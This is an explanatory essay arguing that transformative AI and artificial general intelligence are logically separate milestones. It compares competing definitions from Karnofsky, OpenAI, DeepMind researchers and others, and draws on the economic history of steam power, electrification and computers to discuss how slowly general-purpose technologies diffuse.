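# Transformative AI and artificial general intelligence as separate milestones

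## What transformative AI and artificial general intelligence mean

Transformative AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI) are different milestones that artificial intelligence may reach, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as farming or industry did. AGI is, roughly, an AI system that can do most or all of the thinking tasks people can do, whatever its effect on society. It is an open question whether AGI would change the world that much, and whether AI could do so without being AGI.

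### Transformative AI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, was preparing to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) wanted a term for the developments that would matter most to that work. He began by asking what the most significant events in history were and whether AI could compare with them. He roughly defined transformative AI as AI that sets off "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

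Under this definition, AI might qualify by doing most people's jobs, by speeding up science, or by some route nobody has thought of yet. Karnofsky left the mechanism open because he wanted to include systems that change the world "despite lacking many abilities humans have". One of his examples is AI that speeds up progress in a few very important areas of science but stays limited everywhere else. He counted such cases for two reasons. First, their benefits and risks could differ from those of a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond people in virtually every field) and still deserve attention. Second, his forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years depended on there being many paths to it, some of which don't involve copying most of what a human brain does. His more detailed, three-part definition bears on whether AGI would automatically count as transformative.

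Readers tend to underestimate how large a change Karnofsky had in mind. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because business talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" sounds similar but usually means something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and found that they changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the second and third industrial revolutions. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone likewise ranked electricity and the internal combustion engine below this level of change, since neither alone changed the nature of civilisation as farming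 did. So AI could become as important as electricity and still not be transformative in Karnofsky's sense.

Not everyone defines transformative AI so strictly. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collected four definitions in use by 2019. One requires only "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", and another doesn't mention effects and covers AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. Introductory guides such as AISafety.info use Karnofsky's definition.

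Because his definition is about effects, nobody can certify a new system as transformative by testing it in a laboratory. Forecast dates are also somewhat ambiguous. Muehlhauser noted that when Open Philanthropy gave odds on transformative AI by a certain year, it meant that the change to society might be more or less inevitable by then, not necessarily that it would already have happened.

### Artificial general intelligence

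*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain and could stand in for human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the phrase caught on with researchers who thought their field had become too absorbed in single-task projects such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov.

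The word "general" was once clear enough without a precise definition, because it served to contrast AGI with systems like Deep Blue. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2026 that this is no longer true. AI has become far better than people at some things while remaining worse at others, so the best systems now satisfy some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others. If AI had improved smoothly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, it would have met every definition at about the same time. This unevenness is how some serious people can say that AGI has arrived while others put it a decade or more away. It therefore matters which definition a writer is using, and three of the leading ones measure quite different things.

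OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) approved of this definition's focus on performance but saw two problems. Some abilities that we'd call intelligent, such as artistic creativity, have no clear economic value. Measuring economic value also seems to require deploying the system, and law or public opinion might prevent the deployment of a capable one.

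**Breadth and depth of ability.** Morris and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, proposed defining AGI by what a system can do, whether or not anyone deploys it. They rate systems on performance, which is how well a system does compared with adults who have the relevant skill, and generality, which is how wide a range of non-physical tasks it covers, including learning new skills. A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert AGI" reaches the 90th percentile. They think "Competent AGI" best matches most earlier ideas of AGI, and they place OpenAI's definition two levels higher, at "Exceptional AGI". By their account, a system could be AGI in the ordinary sense and still fall well short of the definition in OpenAI's charter.

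*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It draws on the tests psychologists give to people and divides cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, scored 27%, and its successor GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The test leaves out professional know-how, and Hendrycks and colleagues state that the score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion. A system could score 100% in a laboratory without having any visible effect outside it.

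Definitions also differ in whom they compare a system with, which can change whether it counts as AGI. Morris and colleagues compare a system with people who have the skill in question. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A program that drafts contracts better than most adults but worse than most lawyers would do well against the broad sample and poorly against the skilled one.

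In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined a similar case, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of ability, psychological tests or how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. The claim could not be settled under the economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the results show more reliably that the definitions conflict than where any system stands today.

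A few definitions of AGI are based on impact. *AGI*, a 2025 briefing by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, mentions two: AI that generates $100 billion in profits and AI that brings 10% growth in world GDP. Defining AGI by its effect on world growth rules out AGI that changes nothing. Whether AGI and transformation can occur separately is therefore a meaningful question only if AGI is defined as an ability, as Morris or Hendrycks define it. OpenAI's definition falls in between, since it could be read as describing either what a system can do or what it is actually doing in the economy.

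### Kinds of AI and how they spread

Specialised AI, or narrow AI, is built for one task or field. Toner's examples are programs that recognise zip codes on envelopes, detect credit card fraud or filter spam. Specialised systems can be extremely good at what they do. AlphaGo, for example, plays Go better than almost any person but can do nothing else.

A general agent is a single AI system that pursues goals across many fields with little supervision. Comparison shopping is one example of a task it could do. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe how a shopper looks at a few products, learns from the reviews which features matter, and then widens or narrows the search. They thought OpenAI's o3 model already did this kind of task fairly well in 2025. A full general agent would also place the order, follow up on a late delivery, and then plan a holiday. General agents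 overlap with AGI but are not the same thing. For example, a system that answered every question as well as an expert, but only when asked, would meet some definitions of AGI and would not be much of an agent.

AI services are systems that each do a bounded task and together cover a wide range of work. A traveller abroad may already use one program to translate a menu, another to find the hotel and a third to check a card payment. Between them, these programs do much of what a human guide would do, though none of them understands the purpose of the trip. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that such collections of services, extended to nearly every task, could amount to general intelligence without any single general mind.

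A general-purpose technology starts with plenty of room for improvement, comes into wide use for many purposes, and has many spillover effects. Electricity, the usual example, made light bulbs and telephones possible. "General" here refers to how many parts of the economy use the technology, whereas in AGI it refers to how many abilities one system has. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, point out that generality alone is not enough to bring general change to society. The technology also has to keep improving, reach most of the economy, and prompt complementary inventions. A technology can also have large effects without being general-purpose. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of nuclear weapons, which transformed warfare but have very few uses.

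Diffusion is the spread of a technology into ordinary use, including the reorganisation of work that it requires. A clinic that buys a program to read X-rays, for example, still has to connect it to patient records, train the staff, decide who checks doubtful cases, and find out who is liable for the program's mistakes. These steps might take years, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect steps like them to spread the economic effects of AI over decades, however fast the underlying models improve.

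### The four combinations

If transformative AI and AGI are separate milestones, at any date the world could have reached both, neither, or just one. The cases in the table are imaginary.

| | AGI exists | AGI does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| **AI has transformed society** | One system can do any desk job at expert level. Firms adopt it within a few years, it runs most research, and economic output doubles every few years. | Separate systems design medicines, materials and power plants. Energy becomes very cheap and people live much longer, but no system can work outside its own field. |
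| **AI has not transformed society** | A laboratory's system matches an educated adult at every cognitive task. It costs more per hour than the people it would replace, the law restricts it to a few uses, and the economy grows much as before. | AI filters spam, drafts letters and helps programmers. It is about as useful as the spreadsheet, and progress then stalls. |

A world can move from one cell to another, and two worlds could reach the top-left cell after very different decades, so the order of events matters as well as the end point. AI could transform society before general agents exist (a transformation-first world), or general agents could exist before society has changed much (a general-agent-first world).

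All four cases seem coherent, so the two milestones seem logically independent, meaning that neither implies the other. They can still be statistically related. Being tall and playing professional basketball are logically independent, since some tall people never play and a few professionals are short, but height still helps predict who plays. Karnofsky made the same distinction in 2016, saying AGI would "likely (though not definitely)" be transformative. The two milestones also share causes, because research, computing power and money that bring one closer will often bring the other closer.

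AGI and transformative AI can be logically independent and still be closely linked in a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AGI exists by a certain year. She thinks transformation by that year is 80% likely if AGI exists and 10% likely if it does not. The chance of both is then 24%, of AGI without transformation 6%, of transformation without AGI 7%, and of neither 63%. All four outcomes have some probability, which is consistent with logical independence. But learning that AGI had been built would raise her probability of transformation from 31% to 80%.

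Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider the link between a system's properties and its impact tenuous, would presumably put the chance of transformation given AGI far below 80%. If they lowered it to 10%, the same as without AGI, the two milestones would also be statistically independent, and the chance of AGI without transformation would rise from 6% to 27%. The definitions don't determine which estimate is closer to the truth. The answer also depends on the time horizon, because slow diffusion would weaken the link much more over five years than over fifty.

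The evidence on these numbers includes the history of how long earlier technologies took to change society, engineers' arguments about whether many services could replace one general agent, and results from specialised and general systems. It also includes economists' models of growth, tests of AI on real work, data on who uses AI and at what cost, and forecasts that treat the two milestones separately.

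## Whether either milestone implies the other

Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI leaves a lot to the reader's judgement, so his 2016 essay also gives a more detailed one. AI meets it by passing any of three tests, which concern science, jobs and technologies built around AI. The exact wording of these tests shows where AGI and transformative AI can differ.

### Karnofsky's three tests

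To pass the science test, AI must be able to do everything human scientists would have to do to develop some new technology, without their help. The technology must also become "widely credited with being the most significant driver" of a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky required the research to be unaided to distinguish these systems from the AI of 2016. He acknowledged that people and AI might make even faster progress by working together.

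AI could be transformative without being AGI if it had the many skills needed for a single project, such as inventing a cheap fusion reactor. It would have to understand the existing research, choose between designs, plan experiments, and work out why a prototype failed, but it wouldn't have to teach children or defend a client in court.

The jobs test requires AI that can do the tasks that, in 2016, made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of its wages. The AI must work unaided and cost roughly as much as employing people. The other two tests require less breadth. But Karnofsky wrote of "AI systems" in the plural, so a collection of specialised systems would presumably pass if one drove lorries, another did the accounts, and so on through most of the 2016 economy.

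Measuring AI against the jobs of a fixed date keeps the standard from changing. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people move on to other tasks when machines take over old ones, so AI measured against the jobs of its own day might never do most of them, however much it changed the economy. But modern farm machinery would do very well measured against the jobs of 1800, even though it isn't generally intelligent.

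The remaining test covers surveillance, autonomous weapons and any other technology centred on AI. The technology passes if it becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of a comparable change, even if it has no general ability. A government could, for example, use narrow systems to sift recordings that would otherwise take millions of people to check. Karnofsky listed a leap in surveillance as a possible example of transformation without AGI, but thought that whether it counted would depend on how events unfolded.

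None of these tests requires one system that can do everything. Whether anything could pass the science test without coming close to AGI is harder to judge. Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) describes AI that automates all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, which he calls PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). PASTA could be a single system or a collection. For example, developers might train some AIs to write papers, others to critique designs, and "manager" AIs to divide up the work. Karnofsky wrote that "something narrower" than AGI would be plenty to make this century the most important in history.

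But Karnofsky also described AIs that first acquire generic human abilities, such as learning from textbooks and brainstorming, and then learn science much as a student does. An AI like that would be AGI, or near it, under many definitions. His wording allows for either this kind of AI or a team of specialists. Whether specialists could handle the surprises of research without a generalist is an engineering question.

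### Having an effect and being able to have it

Under the essay's rough definition, transformative AI "precipitates" a transition, while under its jobs test, AI only has to be "capable of" doing the work. Suppose a laboratory builds an AGI that can do nearly any job for $10 an hour but keeps it in the building. The AGI is transformative under the jobs test as soon as it works, but not under the rough definition, because nothing outside the building has changed.

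Karnofsky wrote that neither his rough definition of transformative AI nor his detailed one strictly implies the other, though he thought anything that met the detailed definition would "quite likely" meet the rough one.

Under the science test, the AI only has to be capable of the research, but the technology has to actually change the world. If people invented cheap fusion by themselves and it remade the economy, an AI that could have done all of that research would pass the test even if it had done none of it. Karnofsky surely didn't intend this, and it would rarely matter in practice, since a laboratory with such an AI would have a strong reason to use it.

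Some AI would meet the rough definition and fail the detailed one. A program that made fusion research ten times faster but was useless without physicists would fail the science test because it needs help. It also couldn't do most jobs, and a fusion reactor isn't a technology centred on AI. Yet if fusion then changed the world as much as steam and coal did, the program could fairly be said to have set off the transition. Karnofsky's example of AI that speeds up a few vital areas of science while remaining limited elsewhere could easily meet only the rough definition. Transformative AI without AGI is therefore easier to achieve under the rough definition, which is probably closer to what he wanted to include.

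The rough definition has its own problem, because it is unclear how much of the change AI must cause. Much economic growth since the middle of the twentieth century has depended on software, but few people would say that software alone started it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no consensus that any single technology has ever caused change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Even the steam engine's contribution is disputed, and clusters of technologies seem to have caused the change together. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest AI may be different because it is a general method that produces a cluster of technologies, including computer vision, language processing and robotic learning. If AI contributed alongside cheap energy and new medicines, though, historians might argue for decades over which was the "most significant driver", even if they agreed that AI had started the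 change.

### How likely AGI is to be transformative

Karnofsky argued that AGI would probably be transformative. He took AGI to be a machine that could do any intellectual task a person can, which was Wikipedia's definition at the time. He reasoned that such a machine would likely pass the jobs test, and that anything that passed the jobs test would quite likely bring about a transition.

He gave no probabilities. If both steps were 90% likely, AGI would have at least an 81% chance of being transformative. If they were 80% and 70% likely, the chance would be at least 56%. These are minimums because AGI that failed the jobs test could still be transformative in some other way, such as through a single invention.

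According to a footnote in Open Philanthropy's version of the essay, the first step could fail if AGI costs too much to compete with human workers. A system that charges $2,000 an hour for bookkeeping that a person will do for $25 fails the jobs test, even if its books are perfect. Karnofsky called this a "fairly minor discrepancy" because computing has tended to get cheaper quite quickly.

That view is reasonable for a forecaster looking decades ahead. But if the cost of running the system halved every two years, it would take more than twelve years to fall from $2,000 to $25. During that time AGI would exist but most firms would have no use for it, so the discrepancy matters to anyone asking which milestone comes first. The gap could last longer if developers spent the savings on larger systems.

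Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, gave cost much more weight. They wrote for an Open Philanthropy contest and interpreted its definition of AGI as roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They called this "transformative AGI" and stressed that it is much more demanding than expensive superhuman AGI, or than AGI that is cheap but uneven. Their estimate of less than 1% by 2043 applies only to transformative AGI, so someone could accept it and still expect expensive AGI long before then.

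Karnofsky's footnote leaves out physical work. In 2016 a large share of the world's workers farmed, built, cooked or cleaned. Definitions of AGI usually cover only mental tasks. Morris and colleagues think physical skills would make a system more general but don't require them, and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and touch. So an AGI without good robots might be unable to do most 2016 jobs. It could still pass the jobs test if mental work earned more than half of the world's wages, since Karnofsky accepts a majority of either jobs or wages.

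The second step, from having the ability to causing the transition, depends on whether people are allowed to use the system and how fast they adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this step because they expect diffusion to take decades, and a system's passing every test of ability would not refute that objection.

The two milestones are more strongly independent if AGI means something less than human-level performance. Steven Byrnes, who writes about brain-like AI, thinks of AGI as an algorithm that can "figure things out" and get things done in roughly the way most adults can and toddlers can't. He stresses that "general" doesn't mean "universal". In his view, an AGI might solve a hard problem, build a tool that solves it, or find a way round it, and it might be worse than people in some respects.

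Under a definition like this one, a collection of systems could automate science and change civilisation even if none of them were general. A general algorithm could also be less intelligent than the average person. An artificial apprentice that could learn any trade, but learned slowly and cost more than a human apprentice, would be a remarkable scientific achievement but would have very little effect on the economy.

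This is compatible with Karnofsky's view, because he and Byrnes define AGI differently. Karnofsky's AGI can by definition do any intellectual task a person can, so it already has most of what it needs to be useful. Byrnes's AGI might need years of improvement first. Its developers would presumably try to make those improvements, so even a general algorithm that performed poorly would be some evidence that transformation was coming, though weak evidence about when.

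Toner notes that some people use "AGI" to mean something like OpenAI's o3 model with access to tools, while others mean AI that could run civilisation without humans. By the weaker meaning, AGI arrived in 2025 but did not bring an industrial revolution. AI that could run civilisation would be able to transform the world almost by definition, although it might still be confined to a laboratory.

### Definitions of AGI that include impact

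If AGI must, by definition, bring 10% annual growth in world GDP, the two milestones can't be independent. At that rate, world output would double about every seven years, faster than during the industrial revolution. Most people would consider a few decades of such growth transformative.

The definition of AGI based on $100 billion in profits requires much less. Microsoft and OpenAI used it in leaked documents that *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites. The sum is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, and a firm could earn it from advertising and office software without changing the world much. AGI defined this way must have some effect, but that effect could be far too small to count as transformative.

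In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI by whether they are based on a system's impact on the world, its internals, or its behaviour in controlled settings. They think each of these three types has a fatal flaw.

Their example of an impact definition is the one in OpenAI's charter. They agree that AI that outperformed people at most valuable work would matter enormously, but they object that the definition describes the state of the world, not a property of an AI system. For instance, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They argue that society shouldn't and won't, so AI can't fill the job, however capable it is. They say it would be a category error to test a system alone in a laboratory to see whether it outperforms people at their jobs.

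The best reply comes from Morris and colleagues, who distinguish AI that has replaced a certain amount of labour from AI that is capable of replacing it. Only the first has to be deployed. Many ordinary things have capacities they haven't yet used. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, and engineers can say how much weight a bridge will bear before anyone drives over it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treat capability as intrinsic to a system. Changing "outperform" to "can outperform" in OpenAI's wording would largely remove the category error.

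Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) made more or less this change in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, a definition they say is similar to OpenAI's. The definition refers to measurable performance on tasks, and they treat deployment and the transformation of society as separate stages. They attribute much of the apparent disagreement among forecasters to people forecasting different stages.

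The reply leaves a practical difficulty. Knowing that a glass is fragile is useful because everyone roughly agrees on how hard a knock it has to survive, but there is no such agreement on AI. Aguilera Briones argues that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much access and effort each side gets. A system might outperform a medical researcher if it could use a hospital's records and order tests, but do badly if it could only answer questions. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone could build a test realistic enough to stand in for the messiness of actual jobs. Their objection still holds as a claim about measurement, because "capable of doing most valuable work" may describe a real property of a system that nobody can confirm until the system is widely in use.

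Some definitions of AGI depend on a system's internals, meaning whether it really understands the world, and reasons and plans as people do. Narayanan and Kapoor set these definitions aside because internals are hard to observe, and because systems without humanlike internals have turned out to be able to pass every behavioural stand-in, from the Turing test onwards. They doubt that AGI will be a sudden turning point, but because AI's abilities are so uneven, they expect transformation, if it comes, to happen long before AI is humanlike in every respect.

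Most definitions of AGI are behavioural, which in practice means they rely on benchmark scores. One question on the forecasting website Metaculus defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exam questions in maths, physics and computer science. Such definitions are flawed because developers can build systems that do well on the exam without being much use elsewhere. This kind of AGI is the most clearly independent of impact and the easiest to put a date on, but we learn the least from it about what will happen next.

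Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people will only be able to identify AGI in retrospect. That follows if the term is meant to pick out systems that go on to have a huge impact. If AGI is defined by ability alone, a laboratory could correctly announce it as soon as it was achieved, though the announcement wouldn't settle whether a transformation would follow.

### The case for talking about transformative AI

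Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone recommend the term "transformative AI" for AI with great potential to affect society. They think "AGI" and "human-level AI" imply that we should worry mostly about humanlike or very general systems, when less general systems could also have extreme effects. A government that prepared only for AGI might be unready for swarms of autonomous weapons, which could permanently change war without being generally intelligent.

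They admit that the term's breadth is also a weakness, because writers often don't make clear how much change they mean. They therefore propose three levels. All require practically irreversible change, meaning that no group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available. Narrowly transformative AI changes one area of life, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI changes most important areas, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI also causes extreme changes in measures of human progress and well-being, or reverses trends that had seemed permanent. Only the last matches the scale of Karnofsky's rough definition.

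At each level, they count AI that has the *potential* for such change, since nobody can be certain beforehand what a technology will do. This makes their definition usable in advance, unlike Karnofsky's rough definition, but also very easy to satisfy. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that if the invention of steam power were enough to create an industrial revolution, the Roman Empire would have had one. Judged by its potential, steam power was arguably just as transformative in the first century as in the nineteenth.

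On this reading, almost any AGI would be radically transformative, even if its owner never used it again. AGI could then almost never exist without transformative AI, which undercuts one half of the independence claim. The other half, that transformative AI can exist without AGI, would still hold, because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think many separate services could together replace most current jobs. The wording "precipitates" is more useful for asking which comes first, because it separates the invention from its consequences.

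### Four cases

Four imaginary cases show how much the verdicts depend on the wording.

- **Bundle of specialised tools.** Thousands of separate programs and robots do most of the jobs of 2016 without human help, at ordinary wages. Firms everywhere have adopted them, and the economy has changed beyond recognition. No program works outside its own field.
- **One science.** A program makes energy research ten times faster, but people still run the laboratories. The result is energy so cheap that it transforms how people live.
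- **Costly AGI.** One system outperforms skilled people at nearly all mental work and can direct robots to do most physical work. It costs $2,000 an hour, and hardly anyone uses it.
- **Restricted AGI.** An equally able system costs $10 an hour, but its developer keeps it in-house, perhaps for legal or strategic reasons.

| Case | Rough definition of transformative AI | Detailed definition of transformative AI | Potential for radical transformation | AGI as an ability | OpenAI's definition of AGI |
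|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bundle of specialised tools** | Yes | Yes, by the jobs test | Yes | No, unless the bundle counts as one system | Arguably yes |
| **One science** | Yes | No, because people still do part of the research | Yes | No | No |
| **Costly AGI** | No, while few people use it | Not by the jobs test, but possibly by the science test | Yes | Yes | Yes if it means what AI can do, no if it means what AI is doing |
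| **Restricted AGI** | No, while the restrictions hold | Yes, by the jobs test | Yes | Yes | Yes if it means what AI can do, no if it means what AI is doing |

The column for potential has the same answer in every row, so it doesn't distinguish these worlds. The columns for the rough definition and for AGI as an ability have opposite answers in every row, if the bundle isn't a single system.

That proviso is hard to dismiss, because a coordinating program could send each request to the right tool, so that the user deals with a single assistant. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a future version of o3 that is superhuman at chess because it downloads a chess engine when someone wants a game. Such an agent isn't very different from a bundle of tools with a program that routes requests well. Morris and colleagues' framework offers one way to distinguish a general system from a bundle, since it requires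 a general system to be able to learn new skills. A bundle would fall short if it could only use the tools it already had, but might not if it could build new ones as needed.

Whether an AI that advances only one science would be transformative depends on the size of its effects. By the standard Muehlhauser describes, a cure for a common cancer would be nowhere near enough, and cheap energy would have to do more for humanity than electricity did. Few single fields could plausibly deliver that much, although energy and biology may be among them.

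An AGI too expensive for most jobs may still become transformative before long. The science test, unlike the jobs test, reasonably has no cost limit, since a scientist's work can be worth far more than a scientist's salary. At $2,000 an hour, a year of continuous research would cost about $17.5 million, which is far too much for bookkeeping but very little for a new source of energy. If the system were as good as the best researchers, its owners could set it to work on a few valuable problems, and one success might be enough for a transition.

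Restricting access to an AGI might not prevent a transition either. A company could keep its system in-house and sell the medicines, materials and chip designs it produced, and those products could cause a transition even if the public never used the system. To prevent this, the restrictions would have to cover what the system produces as well as who can use it.

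## What steam, electricity and computers show

Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI uses the industrial revolution as one of its benchmarks, and none of the machines behind that revolution could think. Steam engines, spinning machines and railways each did a narrow job, but together they gave Britain cheap power, prompted further inventions, changed how people organised work, and kept the economy growing for generations.

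The growth was modest. The economic historian Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, put it at 0.6% a year in 1760–80 and 2.4% a year in 1831–73. An economy takes more than a century to double at the first rate and about 29 years at the second. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly write in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that annual growth averaged less than 3% and was remarkable because it lasted for decades.

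### General-purpose technologies

Economists often explain changes like this with the theory of general-purpose technologies, which Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out in 1995. Such a technology is widely used, keeps improving and leads to complementary inventions. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) quotes Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's example of the electric motor, which saved some energy by itself but also let engineers design better factories.

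These features reinforce each other. Better motors make it worth inventing tools that use them, and sales of those tools give motor makers a reason to improve their motors. The same loop can cause delay, because toolmakers may wait for better motors while motor makers wait for customers. In some economic models, output growth slows at first, as firms put money and staff into learning the technology and their old equipment and skills lose value.

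A technology can have these features without being intelligent. David and Wright cite a list of general-purpose technologies that runs from the waterwheel to lasers, and worry that history may be too short to contain so many revolutions.

### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but sixty years later Britain still got as much power from water as from steam. Crafts gives these figures. The costs are for a typical Lancashire textile mill, except the 1760 cost, which is for engines that pumped mines.

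| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.50 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.00 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.00 (in 1910) |

Early steam engines were expensive to run because they worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. High pressure needed stronger boilers, and textile mills could not use it economically until the 1840s. Engineers understood why it saved so much fuel only once the theory of heat advanced after 1850. The coal needed for a given amount of work fell from about 30 pounds in engines before Watt's to 2 in those of the early twentieth century. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any.

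To work out how much steam added to growth, Crafts used growth accounting, which divides an economy's growth among its sources. For Britain as a whole, the equation is:

growth of output = 0.4 × growth of capital + 0.6 × growth of labour + growth of total factor productivity

The weights are roughly the shares of national income that go to owners of capital and to workers. Total factor productivity is the growth left over, which economists usually attribute to better technology and organisation. To isolate steam's contribution, Crafts multiplied the growth of steam power per worker by the share of national income that went to owners of steam engines, and added the savings from engines becoming cheaper to run.

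Between 1850 and 1870, steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year. But income from engines was only 1.2% of national income, so the extra engines raised output per worker by about 0.06% a year. Lower running costs added another 0.06 percentage points and railways 0.26, for a total of 0.38.

Before its peak, steam contributed only 0.01 percentage points a year to productivity growth in 1760–1800, 0.02 in 1800–30 and 0.20 in 1830–50. Crafts estimated that Watt's engine took about 80 years to have a major effect on productivity, and Crafts (2004) put the peak about a hundred years after the invention.

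Crafts notes that this method doesn't show how much slower growth would have been without steam, since people would have invested in other things. It also misses indirect benefits, such as the gains factories made from growing larger and closer together. Crafts thinks these benefits were negligible before 1850 but possibly important afterwards. If they were important later, counting them would make steam's contribution larger but even later.

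These figures fit the view that a cluster of technologies caused the industrial revolution, not steam alone. Inventors originally developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power, and canals helped Birmingham and Manchester grow before the railways came.

### Electricity

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and factories probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the system that electric power eventually replaced. A single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, even if that wasn't the best layout for the work.

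At first, factories put electric motors where the steam engines had been. In 1895, one motor in the basement of a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms through the old system of pulleys and belts. Later, manufacturers gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft. Eventually they put a motor on each machine, an arrangement called unit drive.

Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, let factory owners arrange machines in the order of production. They could use lighter, single-storey buildings, because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, and could alter one part of a factory without stopping the rest. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains that owners couldn't get these benefits just by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor.

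Steam engines still supplied about 80% of the power that drove American factory machines around 1900. Electricity's share was just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. David and Wright found that productivity rose on much the same schedule. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. We'd expect such a broad improvement from a cause that affected nearly every factory.

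Much of the delay was due to cost, not the quality of the motors. Old factories still worked, so it rarely paid to replace them. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, when large regional power stations took over from small generators.

The labour market was changing too. The end of mass immigration from Europe helped push hourly wages, relative to prices, 50–70% above their level a decade earlier, and manufacturers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. David and Wright therefore attribute the surge to the combination of two largely independent developments, electrification and a new way of managing labour. It is hard to say how much electricity would have achieved without the change in management.

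Britain's experience supports the idea that electrification had a general effect, but also shows that the effect depended heavily on other things. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. It caught up quickly because Americans had already made many of the mistakes. Yet total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year in 1924–37, up from 0.6% before the First World War. David and Wright think schools may partly explain this, since American high schools turned out workers who could easily learn new routines, while Britain's apprenticeships declined without an adequate replacement.

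### Computers and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as the productivity paradox. Paul David answered that computers in the 1980s were like electric motors in 1900. David and Wright later calculated that computers had spread through the American economy by the late 1980s about as far as electrification had spread through its factories by the start of the century.

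Productivity growth then picked up. According to estimates that Crafts took from other economists, information and communications technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth in 1974–90 and 1.79 points in 1996–2001. Even the first figure is well above steam's peak contribution of 0.38 points. Statisticians' quality adjustments to computer prices explain part of the difference, but less than 0.2 points by Crafts's rough calculation.

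No single technology dominated growth during the original industrial revolution. Computers supplied almost three-quarters of labour productivity growth in 1996–2001, but that growth totalled only 2.43% a year and did not amount to another industrial revolution. A large measured contribution from AI would therefore not by itself show that AI was transformative.

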